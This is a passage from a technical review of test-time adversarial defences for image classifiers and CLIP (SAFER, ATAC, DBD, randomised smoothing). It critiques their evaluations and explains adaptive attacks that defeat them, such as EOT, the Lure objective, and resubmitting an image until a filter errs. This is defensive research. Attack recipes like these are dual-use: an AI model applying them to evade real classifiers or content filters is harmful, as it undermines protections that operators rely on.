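| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| SAFER's views, plain average | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| SAFER's views, weighted by agreement | 84.5% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| SAFER's views, weighted, worst one dropped | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

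When every image is attacked, SAFER improves on Tent by 52 points, 49 of which come from a plain average of the same views. Weighting the views adds 1.6 points, and dropping the worst one adds another 1.5. When half the images are attacked, weighting and dropping together add only 0.4 points. A single JPEG compression, with no random views, comes within four points of the full method. Koziak and Guo write that their aggregation rule, "not mere view multiplicity", drives the gains, but these figures suggest that the rule contributes little.

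The three-point gain from selection is probably real. The paper reports both 71.7% and 73.1% for the same set-up on art paintings, but a difference of that size changes the four-style average by only about 0.3 points.

Accuracy also depends on adaptation. On art paintings with every image attacked, averaging the views without Tent gave about 47% accuracy by the end of the test, compared with about 75% for SAFER on top of Tent. The version without Tent also had the lowest accuracy on clean images. A likely reason is that the network classifies heavily altered views poorly until Tent renormalises its features.

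The results only partly support the assumption about smoothing. The low-pass filter recovers 38 of the 52 points. Blur alone recovers ten, though the blur in that test may have been milder than SAFER's. Rotations and shifts presumably also contribute, by moving the pixels out of line with the perturbation. An attacker who expects the filters can also put more of the perturbation into the low frequencies that pass through them.

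Koziak and Guo also test a variant, SAFER-A, that trusts the original more when it agrees with the random views. It measures disagreement as s = 1 − cos(z₀, z̄), where z₀ is the original's feature vector and z̄ the average over the random views. The original then gets a weight of

α = 0.65 − 0.4 / (1 + exp(−3(s − 0.2)))

This is 51% when the features point in the same direction and 28% when they are at right angles, still above the 20% a plain average would give. Compared with ordinary SAFER, the variant raises average clean accuracy by about one point and lowers accuracy under full attack by about 16 points. The agreement signal may well detect the attack, but it has little effect in the formula.

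Two further checks used the same kind of attacker. SAFER's accuracy on art paintings was practically unchanged, at 73.3%, when AutoAttack replaced PGD on the substitute network, and it stayed above 65% when the PGD budget rose to 16/255. The AutoAttack result may overstate SAFER's robustness, because AutoAttack does not try to make a wrong prediction more confident and so may not be the best choice for attacking one network through another, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation at test time and found that none significantly improved on ordinary static defences. Against one of the nine, accuracy was 60.9% on images that AutoAttack had made on the base network and 52.2% on images from an attack that kept maximising the loss. Part of that gap arose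 because AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails.

### The EOT attack

The supplement to the SAFER paper describes an attacker who knows about the random views and targets the deployed defence directly. The attacker runs PGD with EOT, drawing K new SAFER views at each step and differentiating through the random transformations. Koziak and Guo ran this attack against SAFER, SAFER-A and the plain average on art paintings, attacking every image with a budget of 8/255. They report approximate ranges covering all three.

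| Views averaged per step (K) | Accuracy of the three versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80–84% |
| 1 | 13–18% |
| 4 | 6–9% |
| 8 | 6–7% |

Tent without SAFER scores 1–2% in this comparison, so SAFER with K = 8 still adds about four to six points. Even that may be an overestimate, since accuracy was still falling slightly between K = 4 and K = 8.

The first row is probably mislabelled. Koziak and Guo describe K = 0 as the ordinary attack through the substitute network, but that attack left SAFER with 72–73% on art paintings and SAFER-A with about 50%. The row's 80–84% matches the two defences' accuracy on clean images. The EOT attack causes a large drop from either starting point.

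Sampling one random view per step was enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy. If the attack used 20 steps, like the ordinary one, it sampled only 20 views of each image, even though SAFER's transformations include rotations of up to 30°, colour inversion and heavy blur. Gao and colleagues found the same with milder transformations. In terms of the toy example with three transforms, there is usually a perturbation within 8/255 that works under nearly all of SAFER's views, and it is easy to find.

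The three versions also ended up with nearly the same accuracy. Koziak and Guo conclude that the random augmentation is the weakness, regardless of the weighting rule, and the small advantage of selection disappears under this attack. The attacker apparently did not need to model the selection, since the attack is described only as averaging over views.

The SAFER paper accepts that its defence protects only against black-box transfer, meaning attacks computed on another network, and calls adaptive attacks an open challenge. It deserves credit for publishing such a clear negative result about its own defence, but the protection may be narrower than it suggests. The black-box attacker lacks the network's weights and also ignores the random views, while the EOT attacker has the weights and accounts for the views. The difference between the two results therefore combines the effects of knowing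 the weights and accounting for the views.

The evaluation does not include EOT on the substitute network. The list of operations is public, so an attacker without the weights could still include those operations in the optimisation. Such an attack might transfer much better, as DI²-FGSM did against MAC just by resizing and padding the image at random. If it did, SAFER would protect only against black-box attackers who leave out the random views.

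### How selection can help the attacker

An invented example with two classes and five views of one image shows what the rule does when the attacker has planned for it. Any two views have a similarity of 0.9 if they favour the same class and 0.1 if they favour different ones. Each view's score is its average similarity to the other four. The rule weights and drops views as SAFER does, but for one image instead of a batch. The last three columns give the pooled probability of the correct class, so the image is labelled correctly when that probability is above 50%.

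| Attack | Probability of the correct class in each view | Plain average | Weighted | Weighted, worst dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the original | 2%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 48% | 58% | 60% |
| Aimed at three views | 40%, 40%, 40%, 90%, 90% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Aimed at all five | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

SAFER's assumption holds when the attacker targets only the original view. The original then scores 0.1 and the other views 0.7, and dropping the original corrects an error that would result from plain averaging.

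If the attacker pushes three of the five views slightly towards the wrong class, those three each score 0.5 and the two correct views each score 0.3. The rule drops one correct view and gives the other a weight of only 17%, so the image is mislabelled. A plain average would have labelled it correctly because the correct views are much more confident. The attacker therefore needs only a narrow majority of views that agree on the wrong class, even if each is barely wrong.

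When all five views favour the wrong class, there is no outlier, so every rule gives the same answer. EOT with an ordinary loss pushes towards this outcome, which would explain why selection and plain averaging did equally badly in Koziak and Guo's test.

Kim and Um acknowledge this weakness in SS-TPT, which also scores views partly by how close they lie to one another. Under ordinary attacks the original's score drops to nearly zero, as intended, but they note that corrupted views could earn high scores if they clustered together. They call such cases rare, which may be true of attacks that ignore the defence, but an adaptive attacker searches for them. Their own adaptive attack, with ten draws per step, reduced accuracy on everyday objects only from 81.0% to 69.3%. However, it used ResNet-50, a budget of 1/255 and seven steps, the same short attack that probably made T-VSS look too robust.

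Agreement can also serve as a switch for a correction, as in *ATAC*, or as a reason to reject an image. Rejection makes the attacker's task harder, because the image must get a wrong label and also pass the check. SAFER always returns a label, so a wrong majority is enough. Attackers have nevertheless managed the harder task:

- Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, attacked their own detector, which flags an image partly by how much the predictions change for its mirror image and a slightly closer crop. With 40 PGD steps at 4/255, between 86% and 99% of images were misclassified and undetected, depending on the network, compared with 16% to 77% when the attack aimed only at the label. With too much emphasis on avoiding detection, success fell to between 15% and 24%, so a badly tuned attack would have made the detector look strong. The evidence is indirect for SAFER, because these views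 are fixed and mild and the detector also uses two signals other than agreement.
- *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers a detector that compares an image's class scores with those of noisy copies. PGD with EOT had limited success, because it made the predictions suspiciously confident. The successful attack gave the image and its noisy copies the class scores of an ordinary picture from another class. It fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

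Dropping a view also makes the output jump. Suppose three undecided views each give the correct class 50% and score 0.5. View A gives it 90%, view B gives it 10%, and both score about 0.3. If A scores 0.300 and B 0.301, the rule drops A and the pooled probability of the correct class is 43%. If the two scores swap, the rule drops B and the probability is 57%. A change of 0.001 in each score reverses the label, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. With weighting alone, the probability would stay at about 50%. An attack that follows gradients can therefore miss a small change that would remove a correct view.

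The same study of adaptive attacks describes a far more extreme case: a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its loss consists of tiny plateaus with jumps between them, and 400 steps of PGD seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. When the attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly noisy copies of the image, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 13.1% the designers had reported. For a version trained on attacked images, it fell to 0.16%, compared with a reported 50.0%.

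SAFER makes only one such choice per batch, and new random views already vary the scores, so a much smaller sample should be enough. The attacker can also avoid the jumps by using BPDA, with weighting alone as the smooth approximation, or by attacking the plain average. The EOT attack succeeded with K = 1, which suggests that the jumps did little to hinder it.

An attacker with a single image in the batch usually has little influence on which view SAFER drops, and can treat the weights as nearly constant. An attacker with several images could try to change the weights for everyone else. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrates this kind of attack on test-time adaptation generally. By controlling 5% of a batch, an attacker could force a chosen label on other users' unaltered images more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted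 pictures. SAFER's shared weights are another possible target, because a few malicious images that made the random views seem to disagree could cause the rule to shift weight back to the original images throughout the batch, including any that carry a perturbation.

Croce and colleagues consider attackers who control one image and attackers who control the whole batch. Koziak and Guo vary the share of attacked images in a batch, but they compute each perturbation only to change the label of its own image. Their tests therefore do not cover an attack on the shared weights.

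## ATAC: a consistency gate with fixed augmentations

R-TPT and SAFER give more weight to views that agree. ATAC (Augmentation-based Test-time Adversarial Correction) checks for a different kind of agreement, which is whether every view moves CLIP's embedding in the same direction. If so, ATAC classifies the image as attacked and corrects the embedding.

ATAC uses the same five views for every image: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15° and 30° in each direction. The default version makes no random draws, so shared-seed, single-seed and fresh-seed attacks on it are identical, and any robustness it has cannot come from unpredictability.

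### The correction and its sign

Let f₀ be CLIP's embedding of the image as received and fᵢ the embedding of view i.

1. Compute each view's drift, dᵢ = f₀ − fᵢ, and the mean drift d̄ = (1/5) Σᵢ dᵢ.
2. Compute the consistency score s = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄).
3. If s is above 0.85, replace the embedding with f* = f₀ + 7d̄ and rescale it to unit length. Otherwise keep f₀.
4. Compare the result with the class descriptions as usual.

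On a clean image, the drifts point in different directions and s stays low. On an attacked image, each view undoes part of the attack, so the drifts point in similar directions and s rises. In ATAC's experiments, s separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly under ordinary PGD. With a threshold of 0.7 or below, the correction also applies to clean images and ruins their accuracy. The step size has little effect once it exceeds 3.

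The formula for f* seems to have the wrong sign. If the views lie closer to the clean image than f₀ does, d̄ points from the views back towards the attacked original, and adding it would push the embedding further in the direction the attacker wanted. The published pseudocode has the same sign. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar defence, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), which adds the difference in the opposite order, fᵢ − f₀. On attacked images from five datasets, this direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one. *ReACT-CLIP* uses the same order as DBD. ATAC could hardly have achieved its published accuracy with the printed sign, so it is probably a misprint, and anyone reimplementing the method should try both signs. The gate is unaffected, because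 reversing every drift leaves the cosines unchanged.

With the sign reversed and m as the average embedding of the views, the correction becomes

f* = f₀ − 7d̄ = m + 6(m − f₀)

A plain average of the views would stop at m. ATAC continues in the same direction for six times the distance already covered.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

ATAC's designers attacked undefended CLIP with ten steps of PGD at 4/255 and averaged the results over 13 datasets.

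| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| TTC | 58.7% | 19.7% |
| R-TPT | 60.4% | 33.1% |
| ATAC | 60.2% | 80.9% |

ATAC classified attacked images better than clean ones on all 13 datasets. The largest gap was on Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photo is from. ATAC got 16.5% of the clean photos right and 65.6% of the attacked ones.

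Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy against a competent attacker, because the budget always allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged. On Country211, leaving every image unchanged would have resulted in accuracy 49 points lower than PGD did. The 80.9% robust accuracy can therefore be replaced with an upper bound of 60.2% without further experiments.

A larger budget should also help the attacker, since it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. But on six of the datasets, ATAC's average accuracy under PGD rose from 60% at 1/255 to 81% at 4/255 and 89% at 127.5/255, and under C&W it rose from 55% at 1/255 to 79% at 4/255. A budget of 127.5/255 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. ATAC would have to give all the grey images the same label, which would be correct for 10% of CIFAR-10, but its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget was 98%.

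*ReACT-CLIP* reports a milder version of this pattern. It corrects the embedding by moving it past an average over noisy copies, and its gate includes a check on how much the prediction changes under a weak spatial transformation. Its robust accuracy over 12 datasets stays at about 60% as the attack budget rises from 1/255 to 16/255. The correction grows with the estimated attack strength, which helps. But the attack is made against undefended CLIP, and since it does no better with 16 times the budget, it is probably a poor test of the defence.

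### How the attack gives away the label

ATAC's designers blame the attack. Untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label, pushes the embedding away from the correct class along the "path of least resistance", and the push itself carries information about that class. The gradient of the loss shows how. With g_c as the text embedding of class c, p_c as its probability and y as the true class, the gradient with respect to the image embedding is, apart from rescaling,

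∇_f L = 100 · (Σ_c p_c g_c − g_y)

where the 100 comes from CLIP's temperature constant of 0.01. The term −g_y stays at full strength however wrong the prediction already is. PGD therefore keeps pushing the embedding away from the description of the right class, and a defence that reverses the push moves towards it. PGD changes pixels and uses only the sign of each gradient, so the embedding follows this direction only roughly.

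An invented example shows how this can correct a mistake CLIP made before any attack. The photo is from Belgium, but CLIP classifies it as being from France. The views undo half of the attack, and the last column shows the result of applying ATAC's correction with the sign reversed. Rescaling would not change the ranking.

| Class | Clean image | Attacked image | Average of views | After correction |
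|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (correct) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| France | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Spain | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

A plain average would still choose France. The correction chooses Belgium because Belgium's similarity recovered the most from the attacked image to the views. This happened because the attacker had lowered it the most, so the defence uses a signal that would not exist without the attack.

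ATAC's designers tested their explanation by varying how much the attack on undefended CLIP depended on the true label. The table shows averages over the same six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy is 58.1%.

| Attack at 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong label | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the embedding as far as possible, without a label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
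| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The targeted attack fools undefended CLIP about as well as the ordinary one, but it lowers ATAC's accuracy by another 46 points. It moves the embedding along g_t − Σ_c p_c g_c, where t is the attacker's target label. At the start of the attack, CLIP's original top prediction dominates the sum, so reversing the movement leads back to that prediction, whether or not it was correct.

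The designers write that the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely in these tests. It disappears on average, but on the texture dataset DTD, accuracy under the early-stopped attack was still 49.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 38.5%. That attack also uses the true label but runs for fewer steps.

They also argue that ATAC still matches or beats its competitors without the leaked information. R-TPT averaged about 33% on these six datasets under ordinary PGD, which reduces ATAC's lead from 49 points to about three. R-TPT did not face the targeted attack, and none of the four attacks took ATAC into account.

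### DBD

DBD makes 31 transformed copies of each image. Twenty-two are random (16 crops with rescaling and flips, and six with added noise), and nine use fixed JPEG compression, colour reduction or filtering. DBD keeps the 16 copies on which CLIP is most confident and computes a score like ATAC's. If the score is above 0.8, the new embedding is f₀ + 2.5(m − f₀), where m is the plain average. Otherwise, the new embedding is m.

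Against attacks on undefended CLIP, DBD's robust accuracy on ViT-B/16 averaged 93.8% over ten datasets, higher than its clean accuracy of 67.8%. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

Most of this robustness depends on moving past the average, m. In Liu and colleagues' tests over 15 datasets and three networks, using m gave 34.8% robust accuracy, while multiplying the step by 2.5 gave 92.1%. Averaging the views without going further protects about as well as earlier multi-view defences did, and moving past the average adds 57 points by exploiting the direction of the attack.

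Liu and colleagues also looked separately at images that CLIP misclassified before the attack. After the attack, DBD labelled 85% to 96% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. They describe this as genuine error correction based on information in the attack, and acknowledge that attacks using the true label leak that label. But an attacker has no reason to supply this information.

In another test, PGD pushed each image away from CLIP's label for the clean image instead of from the true label. DBD then scored 66.8% on six datasets with ViT-B/16, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%. The paper gives the budget as 4/255 in one table and 1/255 in another, with identical results. DBD had recovered whichever label the attack was pushing away from, including CLIP's mistakes. This variant removes the impossible excess over clean accuracy, but the resulting robust accuracy can be just as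 misleading, because the attack still reveals CLIP's original answer and so is no harder to defend against in principle.

The effect is similar with AutoAttack. The DBD and ATAC tests both ran it against undefended CLIP, without attacking the defences themselves. DBD's accuracy was 69.8% on the same datasets and ATAC's was 60.2% on its six datasets, both within about two and a half points of the corresponding clean accuracy. This is probably because AutoAttack usually stops once it has found a wrong label, so it pushes the embedding less far from the correct class.

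The excess also disappeared when Jang and colleagues applied DBD to TeCoA, the version of CLIP trained on attacked images. The combination scored 70.9% on clean and 60.9% on attacked images from Caltech101, slightly worse than T-VSS on both. They kept DBD's original threshold, which may not suit a network trained this way, and acknowledge that retuning it could improve the result.

### Fixed and random views

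The ATAC paper also tests random views, replacing the fixed flip and rotations with flips and rotations applied with probability one half. It evaluates each version using ten-step PGD attacks on undefended CLIP, with 1,600 images from each of five datasets.

| Views | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One flip, four fixed rotations | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| Same, with less symmetrical angles | 64.8% | 76.7% |
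| Random flips and rotations | 65.2% | 33.1% |
| Two flips, eight fixed rotations | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Random colour changes | 65.0% | 2.7% |

Removing the randomness more than doubles ATAC's score in this test, so randomness isn't the source of its robustness. The result doesn't show that randomness is harmful, though. The designers suggest that the random version changed the images too little, and the gate would make this worse. A copy that the random draw leaves unchanged has no drift, so it can't agree with the others. If it counts as zero in the score, one unchanged copy among the five limits s to 0.8, the gate stays closed and the image keeps CLIP's wrong label. A fairer comparison would always rotate each view but draw the angle at random from, say, 15° to 30°.

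DBD's results also suggest that random views are unnecessary against an attacker who ignores the defence. DBD reached 91.2% robust accuracy with only its 16 random crops and the extrapolation, and 88.4% with only three JPEG compressions at fixed quality settings. Unpredictable views could matter only against an attacker who tries to predict them, and ATAC's evaluation did not repeat the comparison with an adaptive attack.

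### Attacks on the whole defence

The ATAC paper presents two adaptive attacks in which the attacker has full knowledge of the views, the threshold and the step size. Both use ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255.

The first attack, Lure, maximises L(f*, y) + s, which keeps the gate open and makes the correction end at a wrong class. To get a gradient through the gate, it replaces the threshold with a steep sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−40(s − 0.85))). Because the five views are fixed, there is nothing to sample and the attacker gets the exact gradient of this smoothed defence, although the designers say that Lure uses EOT.

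The second attack, Avoid, maximises L(f₀, y) − s to make undefended CLIP misclassify the input while keeping the gate closed. The designers built corresponding attacks on TTC. The table gives averages over six datasets, recalculated from the individual results because the published averages are slightly wrong.

| Attack at 4/255 | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on undefended CLIP | 16.5% | 79.7% |
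| Avoid | 2.4% | 24.6% |
| Lure | 1.1% | 7.7% |

Lure removes about nine tenths of ATAC's measured robustness, leaving 3.3% to 15.8% depending on the dataset. The designers call this nontrivial robustness and note that TTC keeps less. All the adaptive results are multiples of 1/240, so each probably comes from 240 images, but sampling error is far too small to explain the drop.

The remaining 7.7% is an upper bound from a short attack. Ten steps allow a total movement of only two and a half times the budget, and the designers don't report restarts or a longer run. They count the time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage of the defence, at 0.65 seconds per image compared with about 0.15 for TTC. At that rate a thousand steps would take about a minute per image, which would do little to deter an attacker. Because the defence is deterministic, the attack would not need to average out sampling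 noise.

Avoid does worse than Lure, perhaps because of its weighting. With CLIP's temperature constant, a change of 0.1 in the similarity to one class can change the loss by about 10, while s contributes at most 1, so the loss gives little weight to lowering s. The designers instead suggest that pushing away from the true class makes the drifts more consistent, so the two aims conflict. They did not try the obvious remedy for both problems, which is to aim at a chosen wrong label and give s a larger weight.

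Liu and colleagues attacked DBD on Caltech101 with EOT and BPDA, using the identity as the approximation.

| Network and attack | DBD, attack on undefended CLIP | DBD, adaptive attack | Undefended CLIP, same adaptive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255, 10 steps | 98.7% | 50.8% | 84.3% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255, 100 steps | 99.4% | 1.3% | 81.1% |

These tests change the network, the budget and the number of steps together, as the T-VSS tests do, so the 50.8% is weak evidence that DBD protects ResNet-50. The ViT-B/16 result is clear, even though 22 of DBD's 31 views were random and the attacker could not know the draws in advance.

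More surprisingly, the last column shows that undefended CLIP still classified 81% of the ViT-B/16 images correctly, so DBD turned mostly correct answers into wrong ones. Liu and colleagues say the attack overfitted to the defence. The extrapolation probably makes this easy because it multiplies any difference between the original and its views, so an attacker who can control that difference doesn't need to fool CLIP on the image itself.

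Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks remain detectable, since the average score was 0.89 and about 81% of the attacked images were above the threshold of 0.8. However, they do not describe any term in the attack that would lower the score, and a high score triggers the correction that the attacker exploits. The other 19% were already below the threshold, and since overall accuracy was 1.3%, DBD must have mislabelled more than nine in ten of those as well.

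## Randomised smoothing with its seed fixed

Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and random versions of a defence using attacks aimed at that defence, which ATAC's designers did not do. Their main example is randomised smoothing, a multi-view defence in which every view is the original image plus random noise. Unlike the defences for CLIP, it has a mathematical guarantee, which depends on drawing fresh noise.

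### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + n) = c ), where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise n is normally distributed and independent for every colour value, with standard deviation σ. So g returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible noisy copies of the image. Suppose f chooses that class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every perturbed image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

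R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). On a colour scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 and a 90% majority give a radius of 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud, and if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues consider every base classifier that is right on a share p_A of the original cloud and find the one that does worst on the shifted cloud. In the two-class case, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the shifted cloud. This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument assumes nothing about f or the attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

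The radius R limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values), not the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correct at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.5, so the guarantee is modest compared with the budgets in the CLIP papers.

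Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the deployed system votes over n noisy copies of the input. It returns the winning class if the lead is clear and abstains otherwise, with at most a 0.1% chance (in the usual setting) of returning a class other than g's. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and the system abstained on 12% of images. Certifying a radius took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. However, the certificate always applies to the ideal g, and Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the deployed vote behaves exactly like g only as n goes to infinity.

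### Resetting the seed before each prediction

In their fixed-seed version, Deterministic Smoothing, Lucas and colleagues add the same n noise patterns to every image. When they attacked this version and the random one with PGD on CIFAR-10, the measured robust accuracies converged at about five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original defence. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions around the image, not from the randomness of the noise.

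Averaging explains why so few copies may be enough. If a single noisy copy gets the right label with probability p, the share of correct votes among n copies has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so it varies less from seed to seed as copies are added. The table shows an invented case with two classes, in which a single noisy copy of an attacked image gets the right label 80% of the time.

| Noisy copies | Vote is correct | Two seeds give different labels |
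|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 5 | 94% | 11% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 0.07% |

Two seeds can still disagree on images near a tie. If a single copy is right only 55% of the time, the seeds give different labels in about 26% of cases with 101 copies. But robust accuracy can match across seeds even when some labels change, because it is an average over many images.

The attacker's gradient also depends less on the seed. The average gradient over many known noise patterns points in nearly the same direction as the average over many unknown ones, so an attacker gains little by knowing the patterns.

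The convergence might be less complete under a better attack. Lucas and colleagues used PGD as Cohen and colleagues had described it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that this attack maximises the average loss over the noisy copies, when it should maximise the loss of the average prediction. Suppose one copy gives the true class 90% and another gives it 0.1%. Pushing the second down to 0.001% raises the average loss a lot but barely changes the average prediction, so an attack on the average loss wastes effort on copies it has already fooled. Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks by maximising the loss of the average prediction. If both versions of smoothing were tested with the weaker attack, their similar scores could hide an advantage for an attacker who knows the noise.

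Lucas and colleagues found an even closer match between the random and fixed-seed versions of a defence based on an energy-based model, a network that can both classify an image and score how likely it is to belong to the training data. The defence adds random noise to the image, then adjusts it step by step to improve that score before classifying it. It can also do this for several noisy copies and combine the results. With one, two or five copies, the two versions were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested.

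Averaging can't explain the match when only one copy is used. Lucas and colleagues attribute it to the refinement, which is deterministic once the noise has been added. Perhaps the refinement turns copies with different noise into similar images, leaving little of the original noise. Fixing the seed did lower the measured accuracy of diffusion purification, a related defence.

### Submitting the same image again

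Some attackers, such as someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, need the classifier to make only one mistake. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. They call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the labels and doesn't have to improve the image between attempts.

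If a defence draws new noise each time and is right with probability p, it is right on all N submissions of the same input with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and N = 20, that is about 36%. With a fixed seed, all 20 submissions get the same label, and there is a 95% chance that the chosen noise gives the right one.

Lucas and colleagues state that pᴺ ≤ q for each input, where q is the accuracy with a fixed seed. This is wrong for some individual images. If the fixed noise happens to produce an error, q is 0 for that image, while the random defence still has a 36% chance of surviving 20 attempts. The comparison holds in expectation over images and the initial choice of seed:

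E[pᴺ] ≤ E[p] = E[q]

Out of 1,000 such images, either version would get about 950 right on the first attempt. After 20 attempts on each image, the random version would have been right every time on only about 360, while the fixed version would still get the same 950 right.

The loss depends on how the errors are spread across images. Suppose instead that 900 images are always right and 100 are right half the time. First-attempt accuracy is again 95%, but about 900 images are classified correctly on all 20 attempts. Voting tends to create this more favourable pattern because it pushes most images close to 0% or 100% accuracy. In the 80% example above, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row rises from 1% with one copy to 30% with five and 99% with 25.

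Lucas and colleagues tested the effect with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped into votes of different sizes. As the number of attempts grew, random smoothing became less accurate than the fixed version at every vote size, including 100. These votes always returned the most common class, whereas Cohen and colleagues' system can abstain. If g classifies an image correctly, abstention limits the chance of any wrong label to 2% over 20 attempts, but the limit rises to 63% over 1,000. The experiment therefore overstates the danger to a system that can abstain.

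Repeating queries can also help an attacker learn about the classifier. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submits each probe five times and trusts only those that always get the same answer, which filters out much of the defender's randomness. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a model through its outputs, objects to drawing new noise for every query for the same reason. Its defence applies the same random mask whenever an input is repeated, but the inputs it gets wrong are then wrong every time.

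A seed that depended on the exact image would not stop a persistent attacker for long, because changing one pixel slightly would produce a new draw of the noise. Lucas and colleagues avoid that problem by using the same noise for all images, but this gives attackers a reason to steal the noise, since it applies to every image.

### What a fixed seed costs

The guarantee for random smoothing assumes that the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image. The vote then has at least a 99.9% chance of returning g's label or abstaining on any given image within the certified radius. With a fixed seed, an attacker who knows the noise can search within the radius for an image on which the vote returns another label, and one such image is enough, even if the vote is right on nearly all the others. This is the difference between a fresh-seed and a shared-seed attack, and Lucas and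 colleagues accept that the certificate no longer holds when the seed is fixed. They add that Deterministic Smoothing should in principle be easier to attack, which makes the similar scores under PGD surprising.

A large enough vote can make up for the loss of secrecy. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove this for a defence that draws its noise t times in advance and then always takes a majority vote over those draws. They set

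t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/β)

where |A| is the number of perturbed images open to the attacker and β is a small failure probability. Suppose that, for most images, a single random draw is right with probability above 1/2 + η under every permitted perturbation. The fixed vote is then almost certain to be right on these images too, whatever the attacker does. The logarithm comes from making the vote reliable on all |A| perturbed images at once.

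A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so |A| is about 17³⁰⁷². With η = 0.1, the formula requires about 87 million draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound with a better constant, still requires about 435,000. The theorem shows that a fixed seed need not be a weakness, but its guarantee does not cover votes over only five or 100 draws.

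Ahmadi and colleagues also tested a vote among 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed set of random filters. Their accuracy under PGD was 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for one network voting over 30 fresh draws of the filters. The training differed as well as the seed, so the half-point gain can't be attributed to fixing the filters. Both systems scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. This suggests that neither attack was well suited to the vote.

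Some defences can keep a certificate without sampling. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) deals with attackers who may alter only a small patch of the image. There are few enough possible views to classify every one and count the votes exactly, which is not feasible with Gaussian noise because it has far too many possible values.

Drawing fresh noise requires trust in the random number generator, because an attacker who tampers with it can corrupt the certificate. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) changed one in every 64 bits from a common generator. The resulting certified robustness was wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

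### Attackers who can only query the model

The case for randomness is stronger when attackers cannot see the network's weights and have to rely on its outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends against attackers who adjust an image by watching how the class scores change. For every query, it multiplies all the scores by one random positive number m, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. This preserves the ranking of the classes, so clean accuracy is unaffected and resubmitting an image cannot change its predicted class. But the gap between the leading classes' scores varies randomly, so the attacker can't easily tell whether the last change to the image helped.

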